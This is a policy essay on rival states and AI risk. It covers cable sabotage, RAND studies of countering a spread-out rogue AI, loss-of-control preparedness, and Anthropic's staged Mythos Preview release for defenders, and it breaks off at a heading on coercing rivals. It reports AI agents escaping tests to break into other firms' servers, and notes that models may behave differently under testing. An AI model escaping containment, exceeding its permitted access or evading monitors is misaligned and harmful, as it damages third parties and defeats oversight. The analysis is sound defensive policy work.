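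Damage from a cut cable does not copy itself, as damage from a flaw in common software can. Traffic moves to other cables, and a country with many connections may have little disruption. Tonga, which had one international cable, lost it to a volcanic eruption in 2022 and waited about five weeks for the repair. A country can therefore defend itself well against cuts by laying a second cable or paying for a repair ship, and rich countries can pay for poorer ones to do the same. This spending resembles a textbook public good, in which contributions add up.

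Extra cables do not stop sabotage, and countries struggle to punish it. On 25 December 2024, the Cook Islands-flagged tanker Eagle S damaged a power cable and four data cables in the Gulf of Finland. Finnish prosecutors accused its officers of dragging the anchor across them. The officers denied doing it on purpose. In October 2025, the Helsinki District Court dismissed the case for lack of jurisdiction because the damage had occurred outside Finland's territorial waters. Finland could seize the ship and repair the cables, but it could not punish anyone without rules that other countries accept.

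Secure internet routing depends more on what other networks do. Each network announces which addresses it can reach, and its neighbors have traditionally accepted these announcements without checking them. In 2008 Pakistan's state telephone company tried to block YouTube within the country, but its announcement leaked abroad and made the site unreachable for much of the world for about two hours. Network owners can now sign their announcements cryptographically, but this helps only where other networks check the signatures and reject false announcements. Each network that checks reduces how far a false announcement spreads, and a few large carriers can greatly limit the spread by themselves, so routing is not a pure weakest-link problem.

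### Protection without treaties

Private firms and volunteers did nearly all the protective work in these cases. Hugging Face detected its own break-in, JFrog fixed its program, PyPI removed the package, and a maintainer rejected the malicious code. Cable owners in many countries already share repair ships under commercial contracts. None of this required a treaty, and much of it happened faster than diplomats could have acted. These cases are evidence against the view that shared systems will stay undefended until governments agree.

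The firms did so well partly because everyone involved wanted to cooperate. OpenAI and Anthropic had reputations and customers to protect, and the organizations that their models attacked could telephone them. The earliest incidents in Anthropic's review dated from April, and the two victims that the company managed to reach had noticed nothing by late July. They learned of the attacks because OpenAI chose to disclose its own incident and Anthropic then chose to look for others. A less cooperative company would have left them unaware.

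Private protection also begins after someone else has made the decision that creates the danger. OpenAI and AISI each chose to switch off the filters, and AISI also chose to leave the internet open. Neither asked the people who run the systems their agents attacked. AISI is a careful institution in a friendly democracy, yet it mistakenly applied an old judgment about internet access to much more capable models. Nothing suggests a rival's military laboratory would be less likely to make the same mistake, and the laboratory would be under less pressure to admit it.

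Rival governments could address that decision in a few narrow ways by promising to keep tests of hacking ability off the live internet, to warn the operators of shared systems quickly when an agent escapes, and to preserve the records. The first promise would be hard to verify, since no state will open its military laboratories to its competitors. But agents that escape onto shared systems leave traces with companies in several countries, as they did at Hugging Face, so at least some violations would be discovered without inspections.

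Existing commitments do not quite cover such cases. In 2015 a UN group of government experts, including Americans, Chinese and Russians, endorsed a voluntary norm against cyber activity that intentionally damages another country's critical infrastructure. The norm does not cover damage by an AI agent that gets out of a test environment, because nobody intended the damage.

Rivals have more reason to agree here than on race pressure, since they run much of the same software and would suffer from the same failures. That common interest weakens when one of them discovers a flaw before the others. Reporting it would protect its own banks and everyone else's, while keeping it secret would give its spies a way into foreign networks. A government that keeps the flaw secret is betting that its rivals, or their AI agents, will not find it too.

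## Two RAND studies of what one government could do against a rogue AI

Hugging Face could shut OpenAI's agents out of its servers, and OpenAI could switch the agents off. A rogue AI is a misaligned system that acts outside anyone's control and may have copied itself across many computers, so perhaps nobody could switch it off. AI companies are building emergency shutdown systems, but according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026), researchers do not yet know whether people could stop a system designed to evade them.

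In 2025 RAND, an American research organization that does much of its work for the US government, published two studies that help show whether the United States could stop a rogue AI for everybody, as it might deflect an asteroid. One reports how officials and analysts handled an imaginary attack by rogue AI. The other examines three drastic measures the United States might try on its own.

### The Robot Insurgency exercise

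*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of one scenario, each with different players, held over two months starting in spring 2025. RAND designed the two-hour exercise for 10 to 16 players, who needed no preparation. They played members of the National Security Council's Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group that advises the president in a crisis. A facilitator played the national security advisor.

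In the first turn, the players learned that a cyberattack had killed 26 people in Los Angeles and caused disruption across the United States. The attackers had targeted driverless cars, drones, robots and the control systems of water and power networks, and there were reports of similar attacks around the world. Nobody knew who was responsible. In the second turn, set a week later, the players learned that AI agents had carried out the attack on their own. The agents had spread through networks worldwide and begun to take over factories. They did not communicate with anyone, and their motives were unknown.

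What the players wanted to do depended on whom they blamed:

| Suspected source | Response the players favored | China's part in it |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and move first to forestall Chinese action elsewhere, for example around Taiwan | Enemy |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Desired member |
| Rogue AI | Lock down networks quickly to stop the agents spreading | Necessary partner |

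The players recognized that they could not do all of this at once. The United States could hardly mobilize against China in the Taiwan Strait while asking it to help search the world's networks.

How sure would the committee have to be before confronting China? Let q be the probability that China launched the attack, W the cost of confronting China when a rogue AI is to blame, and H the cost of cooperating with China when China is to blame. The expected cost of confrontation is (1 − q) × W and that of cooperation is q × H, so confrontation is the better choice only if

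q > W / (W + H)

If mistakenly confronting China would do three times as much harm as mistakenly cooperating with it, the committee should confront China only when it is more than 75% sure that China is behind the attack. Real committees do not have these numbers, but the formula shows why players in every run wanted the government to invest in faster attribution (establishing who is behind an attack).

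Reaching that degree of confidence may take longer than a crisis allows. Hugging Face, for example, learned whose AI had broken in only because OpenAI told it. Between June 2025 and April 2026, RAND ran seven games on a different scenario, in which China inflamed American discontent over AI and then attacked AI facilities. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* reports that players in these games also struggled to settle on a culprit and a response in time to be useful.

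Better American attribution would also convince only Americans of who was behind the attacks. The attacks in the scenario hit other countries too, so officials in Beijing would presumably be asking whether Washington was responsible. They would give little weight to even a sound American finding unless Chinese experts could examine the evidence.

Many players thought the government's current abilities would be insufficient. They did not know which systems to unplug first, or whether a coordinated shutdown was possible. Private AI companies have much of the expertise, and the government would depend on the owners of affected networks for information. Many robots come from abroad, so shutting them down could require help from foreign manufacturers. Many players said an effective response might be nearly impossible if the attacker was a rogue AI that had spread as far as the scenario assumed.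 In the second turn, players in every run wanted to counterattack, and their ideas ranged from isolating an infected data center to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. Players in every run also called international cooperation vital, including with China.

### What four role-plays can show

The report's table lists 50 participants, of whom 17 were current or former government officials and 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. The mix ranged from 11 officials and no analysts in the fourth run to one official and 11 analysts, nine of them junior, in the third. Even so, the clash between responses to China and responses to a rogue AI came up in every run. But all four groups worked from nearly the same script, and RAND chose many of the players for their interest in AI policy.

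The judgment that a response might be nearly impossible deserves less weight. RAND's designers decided that the agents had already spread worldwide by the second turn, so the players' reaction is not evidence that real agents could spread that far, or of how likely that is. The designers also made the players' hardest problem easier than it would be in reality by telling them after one week who was responsible.

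The exercise shows that experienced Americans would want Chinese help against a rogue AI, but it can't show whether they would get it, because nobody played China. A Chinese government that suspected an American laboratory of releasing the agents might demand access to that laboratory first. It might also try to take advantage of the crisis, and the American players worried enough about this to ask for ways to deter other states from doing so.

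Smith and colleagues present gaming as a way to explore a problem when nobody yet knows which factors matter or how they are related, and RAND does not claim to have forecast anything. They plan further runs in which players may have a tool for rapid attribution or better-protected infrastructure. These runs would test preparation at home more directly, because they could show whether players with those advantages still felt they needed Beijing. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights On Artificial Intelligence Loss of Control Across Five Scenarios* covers 26 later games. Two of its five scenarios concern energy in Europe and on the Korean Peninsula.

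### Three measures a state could try alone

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) considers electromagnetic pulse weapons at greater length than the players who suggested them could in two hours. It also considers shutting down the internet and deploying specialized AI against the rogue one. Vermeer chose measures that could have worldwide reach and that the United States might carry out alone at short notice. He assumed that the rogue AI had spread around the world, or soon would, and that it threatened the survival of the government or the well-being of humanity at large, since a lesser threat would not justify the damage from these measures.

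**Nuclear pulses.** A nuclear warhead that explodes high above the ground sends out an electromagnetic pulse, which can damage electronics and power grids over a wide area. A government could use one to try to destroy the equipment the rogue AI runs on. But buildings weaken the pulse. Metal siding without windows cuts its strength tenfold, and the large computing centers that would be the main targets may be especially well shielded. Vermeer thinks no one can know what effect a pulse would have without setting one off.

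The number of warheads is another obstacle. One explosion produces a strong pulse over roughly 100,000 square kilometers. Covering a tenth of the Earth's land, about 15 million square kilometers, would take some 150 explosions, with pauses of unknown length between them while the atmosphere recovered. Fewer would be enough if the government knew which data centers to hit, but then it could often cut their power instead and do much less harm.

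The pulse might hurt people more than it hurts the AI. It could wreck power grids in every country beneath it, while the AI restored itself from backups or kept running on shielded machines. Countries far from the target might suffer as well. In 1962 an American nuclear test high above the Pacific put out streetlights in Hawaii, about 1,400 kilometers away, and its radiation damaged several satellites, including Britain's first.

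Other nuclear powers would also see what looked like the start of a nuclear attack, and Vermeer warns that they, and even partner nations, might respond in kind. Washington could try to prevent this by explaining its intentions beforehand, but Russia and China would have to believe the explanation during a crisis in which they might already suspect the United States of attacking their networks.

**An internet shutdown** would make it harder for a rogue AI to copy itself and to coordinate its copies. Vermeer considers three ways to cause one. One is to make the largest carriers stop announcing which addresses they can reach. Most of these carriers are probably outside the United States, so the US government would need simultaneous control over companies it cannot command.

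Another measure is to shut down the servers at the top of the domain name system, which translates website names into numerical addresses. Of the internet measures, this comes closest to something one government could do, because nine of the 12 organizations that run these servers are headquartered on US territory. The other three are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. But other servers keep copies of the records, so most lookups would fail only after about a day. A capable AI could also use the numerical addresses directly, since the names exist for people's convenience.

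The third is to disconnect the cables and the exchange points where networks meet. There are more than 1,000 exchange points and more than 600 active or planned undersea cables. Disabling the busiest 10 or 20 exchange points and certain groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic. But satellites and private links would remain, and Vermeer concludes that traffic would probably only slow down even if every exchange point failed.

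All three methods would interrupt payments, emergency services, industrial controls and military communications in countries that had no say in the decision. Vermeer discusses retaliation only in connection with nuclear pulses, but shutting down the internet seems to carry that risk too. A government that lost its cables and payment systems on the same afternoon could easily suspect that a war was starting. Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI. People would still have to remove it from each infected machine and coordinate that work worldwide without the internet.

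**Counter-AI.** The remaining option is to fight the rogue AI with narrower AI tools. One type, which Vermeer calls digital vermin, would copy itself from computer to computer and use up the processing power the rogue AI needs. The other, a hunter/killer AI, would track the rogue AI down and delete it. Neither exists. A tool with enough freedom to beat a capable opponent might be too independent for its makers to control, while a more controllable tool might lose. A built-in off switch would help people recover afterward, but it would also give the rogue AI something to attack.

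Vermeer still thinks this option is more likely to work than the other two. The defenders could give their AI whole data centers, while the rogue AI would have to steal computing power from scattered machines whose owners were trying to keep it out.

Either tool would have to enter computers in other countries, and self-spreading software is hard to confine to its targets. In 2017 the malware NotPetya, which the American and British governments attributed to Russia's military, struck Ukraine and then crippled companies around the world, including the Danish shipping line Maersk. A government that found an American program spreading through its hospitals and power plants would have trouble telling it from the rogue AI, and might well treat it as an attack.

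### Why foreign help keeps coming back

The carriers and exchange points are the clearest limit on what the United States could do alone, because it does not control enough of them. It could set off a nuclear pulse or release a counter-AI without anyone's consent, but both would damage or intrude on the countries whose help it would need afterward. Clearing a rogue AI out of the world's computers is like eradicating smallpox, because copies that survive in one country could spread again from there. Local authorities and engineers would have to do much of that work, and they would be less willing to help a government that had just knocked out their power grid.

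Hunter/killer AI is the best counterexample. If one country's AI were much stronger than the rogue one, it might remove the rogue AI from computers everywhere, and foreign governments might forgive the intrusion. A modest precedent is the 2021 operation in which police from eight countries took over the criminal network Emotet. They used it to send out an update that removed the malware from infected computers, including those in countries that had taken no part. But Emotet did not fight back, and the operation depended on cooperation among police forces.

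Even if nearly every government agreed to disconnect the exchange points, traffic might not stop. Vermeer sees more promise in countries planning together before a crisis, so that each could act quickly on its own territory and no single country would have to act everywhere at once, but he does not say this would be enough. He concludes that the world has to avoid such a crisis because no reliable remedy exists.

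These conclusions apply to an AI that has already spread. Vermeer deliberately left out local measures such as cutting power to a data center, which a government can order on its own soil without consulting anyone. Such an order might be enough against a rogue AI still confined to a few American buildings, so how much the United States can do alone depends heavily on how early it detects the AI.

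### Preparation at home

Loss of control over an AI is hard to detect early. In the RAND report *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) found no consensus on which abilities could lead an AI to escape control or which warning signs to watch for. Developers mostly rely on their own tests and monitoring, and models may behave differently in a test than in use. There are also no clear thresholds for when an incident should trigger an emergency response. If an AI gains control of substantial resources before anyone detects it, containment may fail.

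Much of what Somani and colleagues recommend needs no foreign partner: drills and containment plans at AI companies, reporting channels, whistleblower protection, and better security against model theft. As a step in this direction, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* in October 2026, with ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test highly capable agents. The practices include monitoring agents for unexpected activity, preserving evidence, shutting agents down, and notifying the government and affected parties. According to the National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, developers should also expect agents to find and exploit weaknesses frequently.

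The guidance covers "control incidents", in which an agent takes significant actions that neither its operator nor an adversary instructed. An agent that a foreign spy had manipulated would not count. To classify an incident, investigators would therefore need to know whether someone had directed the agent, and the players in the RAND exercise could not determine that in the first turn. Careless companies, at home or abroad, can also ignore the guidance.

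Some preparations are useful no matter who the attacker is. The players called these "no-regret" responses, and their examples were stronger defenses around critical infrastructure and military communications, isolation of data centers that might be compromised, and plans to neutralize dangerous robots and vehicles. They also wanted backup systems for finance, food and health care, which could give a committee more time to decide whom to blame. *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions* (Eddy, 2026) reports that CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, has since issued guidance to government agencies and operators of critical infrastructure on containing AI-driven intrusions faster.

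*Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, discusses another RAND paper, which is optimistic about safeguards for American infrastructure even against an AI far more capable than people. The post argues that such safeguards, if they worked, would also protect against a rogue state, a company trying to seize power and dangerous open-weight models, unlike methods that only make one developer's AI safe. This is the strongest argument for defense at home, because the defender wouldn't need to know or persuade the rival. But it depends on a defense that holds against an opponent more capable than the people who built it, and nobody has demonstrated one. Manual controls at a waterworks would offer less protection, but they don't depend on outwitting an AI.

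In *The AGI Rideout Strategy*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) make a broader case for resilience. They want the United States to put avoiding strategic disaster ahead of winning the race to advanced AI, without trying to slow the technology down. One of their reasons is how rivals react. In a podcast about the strategy, RAND's *AGI Rideout* (2026), Frelinger says that expectations about the future of AI leave much room for misunderstanding between countries. Backups for hospitals and banks threaten nobody, but a rival could not tell whether the owner of a hunter/killer AI able to enter any computer in the world would use it only against rogue systems.

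Somani and colleagues also call for a shared definition of loss of control and more coordination between countries. Governments could agree on a definition and on thresholds without revealing their models or opening their laboratories. Two governments that used the same thresholds could at least agree that an emergency had begun, but they would still have to act on it. If a rogue AI first appeared in a Chinese data center, the Chinese authorities would be the ones able to cut its power in the first hours, and American drills and backups would give them no additional reason to do so.

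## Giving defenders a head start

Nobody has built the AI hunters that Vermeer described, but AI companies have begun to use strong models for a less ambitious defense. They give a new model to selected defenders first, so that those defenders can find and fix flaws in their software before attackers have a similar model. This doesn't require rivals to agree, so if it works well enough, a careful country may need much less cooperation from them than the earlier cases suggest.

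### Defense as a substitute for agreement

In 2022 Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell and later joined Anthropic, called for "defensive deployment", in which careful developers put AI systems to work quickly once they are confident the systems are safe, for instance on safety research and repairing security holes. He compared developers of powerful AI to people racing through a minefield in which a single mine could kill them all. Careful developers can't just stop, because careless ones would get ahead. With defensive deployment, a misaligned system would find fewer security holes to exploit and would struggle to gain money and allies in a world full of safe systems about as capable as itself.

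On this view, careful parties don't have to persuade careless ones, as long as together they are strong enough to contain them. Karnofsky acknowledged that this is hard. Training a system to behave well may only teach it to hide dangerous behavior until people can no longer stop it, so a developer may never have good grounds for confidence that its system is safe. Developers are also likely to think their own systems are safer than everyone else's. Even if safe AI took only about 10% more effort than dangerous AI, he expected a nerve-racking time, because so many developers might not make the effort. He proposed defensive deployment alongside other measures, including government-led worldwide monitoring and efforts to avoid races.

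Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, made a related proposal in 2023 called defensive acceleration. He wanted people to speed up the development of technologies that make protection easier than attack, such as vaccines, cleaner indoor air and the formal verification of software. Cleaner air protects people against both natural and engineered diseases without threatening anyone, and those who provide it do not have to decide who is dangerous.

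In January 2025 Buterin, the best-known advocate of defensive technology, accepted that developing it faster might not be enough if extremely capable AI arrived within a few years. He suggested making people legally liable for harm from AI. If that proved too weak, he favored a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99% for a year or two, using chips that would run only with regular approval from international bodies. This would work only if rival governments accepted those bodies.

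Unlike the vaccines Buterin describes, a model that finds flaws in software can help attackers as well as defenders. It favors defense only while defenders have it and attackers don't.

### Who got Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to release the model to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes the model as better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. In one of Anthropic's tests, which started from known faults in the Firefox browser, Mythos Preview produced a working attack in 181 of 250 attempts, while the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 produced two. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026) notes that Anthropic had switched off some of the browser's protections for the test and that nobody has independently repeated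 it.

Anthropic widened access in stages:

| Date in 2026 | Who gained access |
|---|---|
| Some weeks before 7 April | Many of the launch partners |
| 7 April | 11 named partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and over 40 other organizations |
| 2 June | About 150 more organizations in more than 15 countries, many of them in power, water, health care and communications |
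| 21 August | Users of Claude Security, Anthropic's code-scanning product, who could now use the successor model Mythos 5 |
| 6 October | Security teams that pass Anthropic's checks for one of three levels of access |

The 11 named partners were all based in the United States. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says the second group was chosen for how many people a successful attack on each organization could affect, more than 100 million in most cases. This is a sensible way to protect the most people quickly, but it left smaller organizations waiting, and governments whose hospitals or banks were not on the list had no say.

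The October system is more open. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026), the lowest level, Defense Access, covers investigating break-ins and analyzing malicious software, and even individual researchers can apply if they have a record of reporting flaws. The middle level adds authorized practice attacks. The highest is for a small group that may test systems such as power grids and interbank transfers, and Anthropic reviews those applicants together with the US government. A foreign grid operator that wants the strongest protection therefore needs approval from an American company that consults the US government.

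Defense Access would have helped Hugging Face in July, when the safety filters of commercial models blocked its investigators. But a company would have to apply before it needed help, because Anthropic aims to answer applications within a few days and OpenAI's agents spread through Hugging Face's servers within hours. The filters also remain strict with Defense Access. When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5.5 on simulated cyber operations, the filters intervened in 46 of 50 attempts with Defense Access and in none with the middle level of access.

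OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra but limited access to its hacking abilities. On 1 September it said Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for hacking ability in its own safety framework, and two days later it began releasing the model. Only a small group of testers would get the full hacking abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). The public version refuses advanced hacking requests. OpenAI plans to loosen the limits for more customers through a program called Daybreak.

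This gives defenders a different kind of head start. Attackers could not use Mythos Preview unless they stole it or misused a partner's access, but they can buy access to Astra and try to get past its filters. Anthropic now relies on filters too. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* (2026) lists Claude Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 among the models that anyone can use with restrictions. In May, Anthropic wrote that no company, including itself, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of models like Mythos. Either filters improved a great deal over the summer or the companies came to accept more risk, and outsiders cannot easily tell which.

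### What the defenders repaired

Early in the project, maintainers fixed a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg. According to Anthropic's first update on *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity by 22 May. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing the model.

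CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, and that Anthropic found 5,500 more in open-source software between April and October. Reviewers had rated more than 33,000 of them high or critical. Punto Informatico adds that developers had released over 9,300 fixes by October and that the data came from 33 organizations.

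That is about one repair for every 14 flaws. The ratio probably understates the progress, since one repair can fix several flaws and many flaws are too minor to fix urgently. Anthropic believes the true numbers are at least five times higher, because most partners did not supply data. But the company has an interest in reporting large numbers, and few outsiders can check what companies find in their own private code.

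Open-source software is easier to check, and its record is much worse. By 22 May Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to open-source projects, which had repaired 75 of them. Anthropic expected more repairs soon, since projects usually get 90 days before anyone publishes a flaw. But it admitted that its reports were adding to an overloaded system. Some maintainers had asked it to slow down.

The next months did not bring the expected surge. The security company VulnCheck, a persistent skeptic of the project, followed Anthropic's public list of findings in VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026):

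| | 8 September | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Findings in open-source software | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Findings made public | 2,736 | 7,349 |
| Marked as fixed | 202 | 217 |
| Marked as duplicates | 2 | 1,670 |

Anthropic's list misses some repairs. VulnCheck counted 442 published flaws that it could credit to Anthropic, about twice as many as the list marks as fixed. The jump in duplicates may be partly good news, because a duplicate can mean that somebody else found and reported the same flaw. But if other defenders can find these flaws independently, attackers can too. Even if the real number of repairs were ten times what the list shows, most of the findings would still be open.

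The reports cause some of the delay. Help Net Security describes how the software company Echo compared Mythos Preview's severity ratings for 27 flaws it had found with later independent ratings. The model had rated eight of the flaws critical, but only one of those eight was also rated critical independently. A maintainer who started with the flaws the model rated most severe would have spent time on the wrong ones. Anthropic now also offers projects a scanning service that leaves more of the checking to them. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of the 34 published reports and confirmed six as minor flaws, with nine still to assess.

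VulnCheck also points out that attackers are known to have exploited only two of the 442 flaws, and takes this as a sign that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. That may be right, but the number would also be low if the program repaired flaws before attackers found them, or if attackers did not yet have a model like Mythos. The number will be more informative once such models are common.

Companies that own their code do much better at repairing it. In three weeks, customers of Claude Security used a weaker model to repair over 2,100 flaws. Anthropic attributes the difference largely to the fact that volunteers maintain most open-source projects and have to coordinate each disclosure. Money could help those volunteers. In April Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use of the model but only $4 million in donations to open-source security organizations, a strange balance for a program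 that soon ran short of people to make repairs. In August it added a $35 million fund for open-source security, according to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026).

Anthropic hopes defenders will eventually have a permanent advantage, because developers will check their software with strong models before releasing it. That depends partly on whether software runs out of serious flaws. Mozilla found more than ten times as many flaws in Firefox with Mythos Preview as it had found with Opus 4.6 two versions earlier, so Firefox was not close to running out in the spring. If a much stronger model searched Firefox next year and found almost nothing new, that would be real evidence for Anthropic's hope.

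### How much time the head start buys

Three estimates give a rough idea of when Mythos Preview's head start ends. In May 2026 Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, estimated that open-weight models were about 4 months behind the frontier. In July AISI estimated that two Chinese models were 4 to 7 months behind on cyber tasks. In June Anthropic wrote that it expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months.

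| Estimate | When others match Mythos Preview, if it holds |
|---|---|
| Epoch AI: 4 months | August 2026 |
| AISI: 4 to 7 months | August to November 2026 |
| Anthropic: 6 to 12 months from June | December 2026 to June 2027 |

The first two rows count from 7 April and assume that an average lag applies to one unusually strong model, so their dates may be too early. None of the estimates covers a model that a government keeps secret. Attackers also need time to learn to use a new model well. Still, a planner should probably count on a head start of months rather than years, and Anthropic wrote in April that defending the world's critical software might take years.

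To see what a few months are worth, suppose that owners repair half of the remaining vulnerable systems every two months. This is an invented rate. The share still exposed after t months is

E = (1/2)^(t/2)

After 4 months 25% of the systems are exposed, and after 7 months about 9%. Three additional months of lead thus remove almost two thirds of the remaining targets. But owners can't install a repair until someone has found the flaw and written one, and that time comes out of the lead:

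| Time until a repair is available | Exposed after a 4-month lead | Exposed after a 7-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 9% |
| 1.5 months | 42% | 15% |
| 3 months | 71% | 25% |

Developers took two weeks on average to repair a serious flaw that Mythos Preview had found, but that average excludes flaws nobody had repaired yet. The last row is close to the customary 90 days, and a project that took that long would use up most of a four-month lead. If nobody writes a fix for a flaw, every affected system stays exposed, however long the lead is.

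The invented rate isn't far from how fast organizations have fixed flaws in practice. Verizon's *2024 Data Breach Investigations Report* found that organizations took about 55 days to fix half of the flaws on a US government list of those that attackers were already using. About 8% were still open after a year. If the number had kept halving every 55 days, only about 1% would have been left, so the slowest systems take far longer to fix than the formula assumes. Verizon's 2025 edition found that organizations fully repaired only about 54% of the flaws in internet-facing equipment, such as the devices that guard a company's network, during the year. The median repair took 32 days.

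Both reports describe flaws that owners had urgent reasons to fix, so ordinary flaws probably stay open longer. The reports also predate the surge in flaws found by AI. Help Net Security cites Echo's July 2026 survey of more than 80 American security leaders, in which 37% named finding more flaws than they could fix as the biggest obstacle to safer software supplies. Owners may speed up as AI tools take over more of the testing, and Anthropic reported in May that companies were already releasing repairs much faster. If owners repaired half the remaining systems every month instead of every two months, a 4-month lead would leave about 6% exposed instead of 25%.

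Attackers can also find a flaw by comparing the versions of a program from before and after its repair, then attack owners who have not updated yet. Better models make that quicker. The head start on such a flaw may end on the day the repair comes out, whatever the lag between American and Chinese models.

Developers in several countries could make the head start more dependable by agreeing to give the maintainers of shared software a few months with each strong open-weight model before publishing it. At present, any developer, in China or elsewhere, can publish such a model without warning. Compliance would be unusually easy to check because maintainers know when they got access and the publication date is public. China's banks run much of the same software, so the Chinese government would have some reason to want this agreement. The agreement would not cover models that nobody publishes,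 and a developer that waited would lose its main advantage if a competitor published first.

### Staying ahead as a defense

The lag between countries is partly a matter of policy. On 20 November 2026 the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that American laboratories needed to keep their lead because it was the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He also said that Chinese models were behind every AI-based attack now seen, according to a fuller account in Folha de Pernambuco, *Scott Bessent diz que ataques com base em IA vêm de modelos*.

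He was wrong about that, as the break-ins at Hugging Face and the Medicare portal show. But those were accidents, and Bessent may have meant deliberate attacks by criminals and spies, who have good reason to prefer open-weight models that no company monitors.

His broader argument is more plausible. If American companies have the best models, American defenders can look for flaws before anyone else can. A longer lead gives them more time, and the government can try to lengthen it without Beijing's consent by restricting China's access to advanced chips.

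On 16 November the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released a new rule on such chips. The rule took effect three days later. Chinese companies had been able to rent computing power abroad on chips they could not buy. BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to stop them from using data centers in third countries to get around the existing restrictions.

The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that anyone sending advanced chips to a data center needs an American license if they know it provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China or another country under an American arms embargo. This applies wherever the data center is. The threshold is roughly the computing power of 760 Nvidia H200 chips, which is small by the standards of frontier AI. The rule can also cover chips that are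 already installed if their owner later starts renting them out this way. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) adds that advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need licenses, with an exception for qualifying American-owned users.

Like Australia's planned standards for AI companies, the rule reaches foreign firms through something they want, in this case American chips. It depends on data centers abroad finding out who their customers really are and reporting it truthfully, and on China lacking good chips of its own. Bessent said Chinese companies were ordering few H200s while they built up their own industry, which he thought was probably many years behind.

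Nobody has shown how many months the rule will add to the American lead. The United States first restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, and in July 2026 AISI still found the Chinese models it tested only 4 to 7 months behind. The gap might have been smaller without the restrictions, or they might have mattered little, since developers keep learning to do more with fewer chips. In the repair example, extending a 4-month lead to 6 months would cut the exposed share from 25% to 12.5%. If owners instead made repairs twice as fast, the share would fall to 6% with the original 4-month lead. Rivals would have no reason to see faster repairs as a threat, but a government that pursues a lead may push them to hurry.

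A lead is worth having if defenders use it. American companies had the strongest models throughout 2026, but the open-source software that Americans share with everyone else still had tens of thousands of unrepaired findings in November.

### Accidents behind the frontier

A lead offers much less protection against a rival's accidents than against its attacks. Suppose a Chinese power company gives an AI system control of part of its grid after too little testing, and the system fails. There was no attack that an American team could have prevented by repairing a flaw. A six-month lead in American models would hardly matter, because even a less advanced system can fail badly when it's given control it shouldn't have.

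The same goes for escapes from test environments. If AISI's estimate holds, then between November 2026 and February 2027 Chinese laboratories would have agents about as capable as those that broke into Hugging Face. The American lead delays such an accident by a few months. Repairs made in that time would leave an escaped agent fewer ways into other people's systems, but they would not make the laboratory more careful with its tests, and a laboratory trying to catch up may be tempted to be less careful.

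Being ahead also means meeting new dangers first, as American companies did in the summer of 2026. Karnofsky's argument depends on the careful party making its systems safe before deploying them, but in July OpenAI could not keep its agents inside a test. Others can benefit somewhat from these failures. OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI published what went wrong, and a Chinese laboratory could use their reports to avoid the same mistakes.

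The United States could offer a Chinese laboratory its safety methods and the fixes its companies had made, and it could restrict the chips the laboratory used. But the Chinese operator and Beijing would still decide whether to connect a poorly tested system to a power grid, and how long to test it first.

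## Threatening to sabotage a rival's reckless project

Suppose a government has strong evidence that a rival will deploy a dangerous AI system within two years. Home defenses and repairs to common software would limit some of the damage, but the rival would still decide whether to deploy the system. Some researchers call this the rival AI deployment problem and say the government can accept the deployment, negotiate an agreement beforehand, or try to coerce the rival into stopping.

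Acceptance avoids a conflict but leaves the safety of the system to the rival. Great powers have sometimes chosen it. For example, the United States did not attack the Soviet nuclear program from 1945 to 1949, when no other country had nuclear weapons. An agreement could ban some uses of the system and require it to pass safety tests, but each government would have to believe that the other was keeping its word. Coercion can mean sanctions, secret sabotage or military strikes, and a government can begin it without the rival's consent.

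The effort to stop Iran's nuclear program shows how coercion can escalate. Western governments imposed sanctions, and then the computer worm Stuxnet, which most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, damaged Iran's centrifuges. These measures delayed the program but did not end it, and in June 2025 the United States and Israel bombed Iranian nuclear sites. Unlike Iran, the countries that lead in AI have nuclear weapons they could use to retaliate.

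### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

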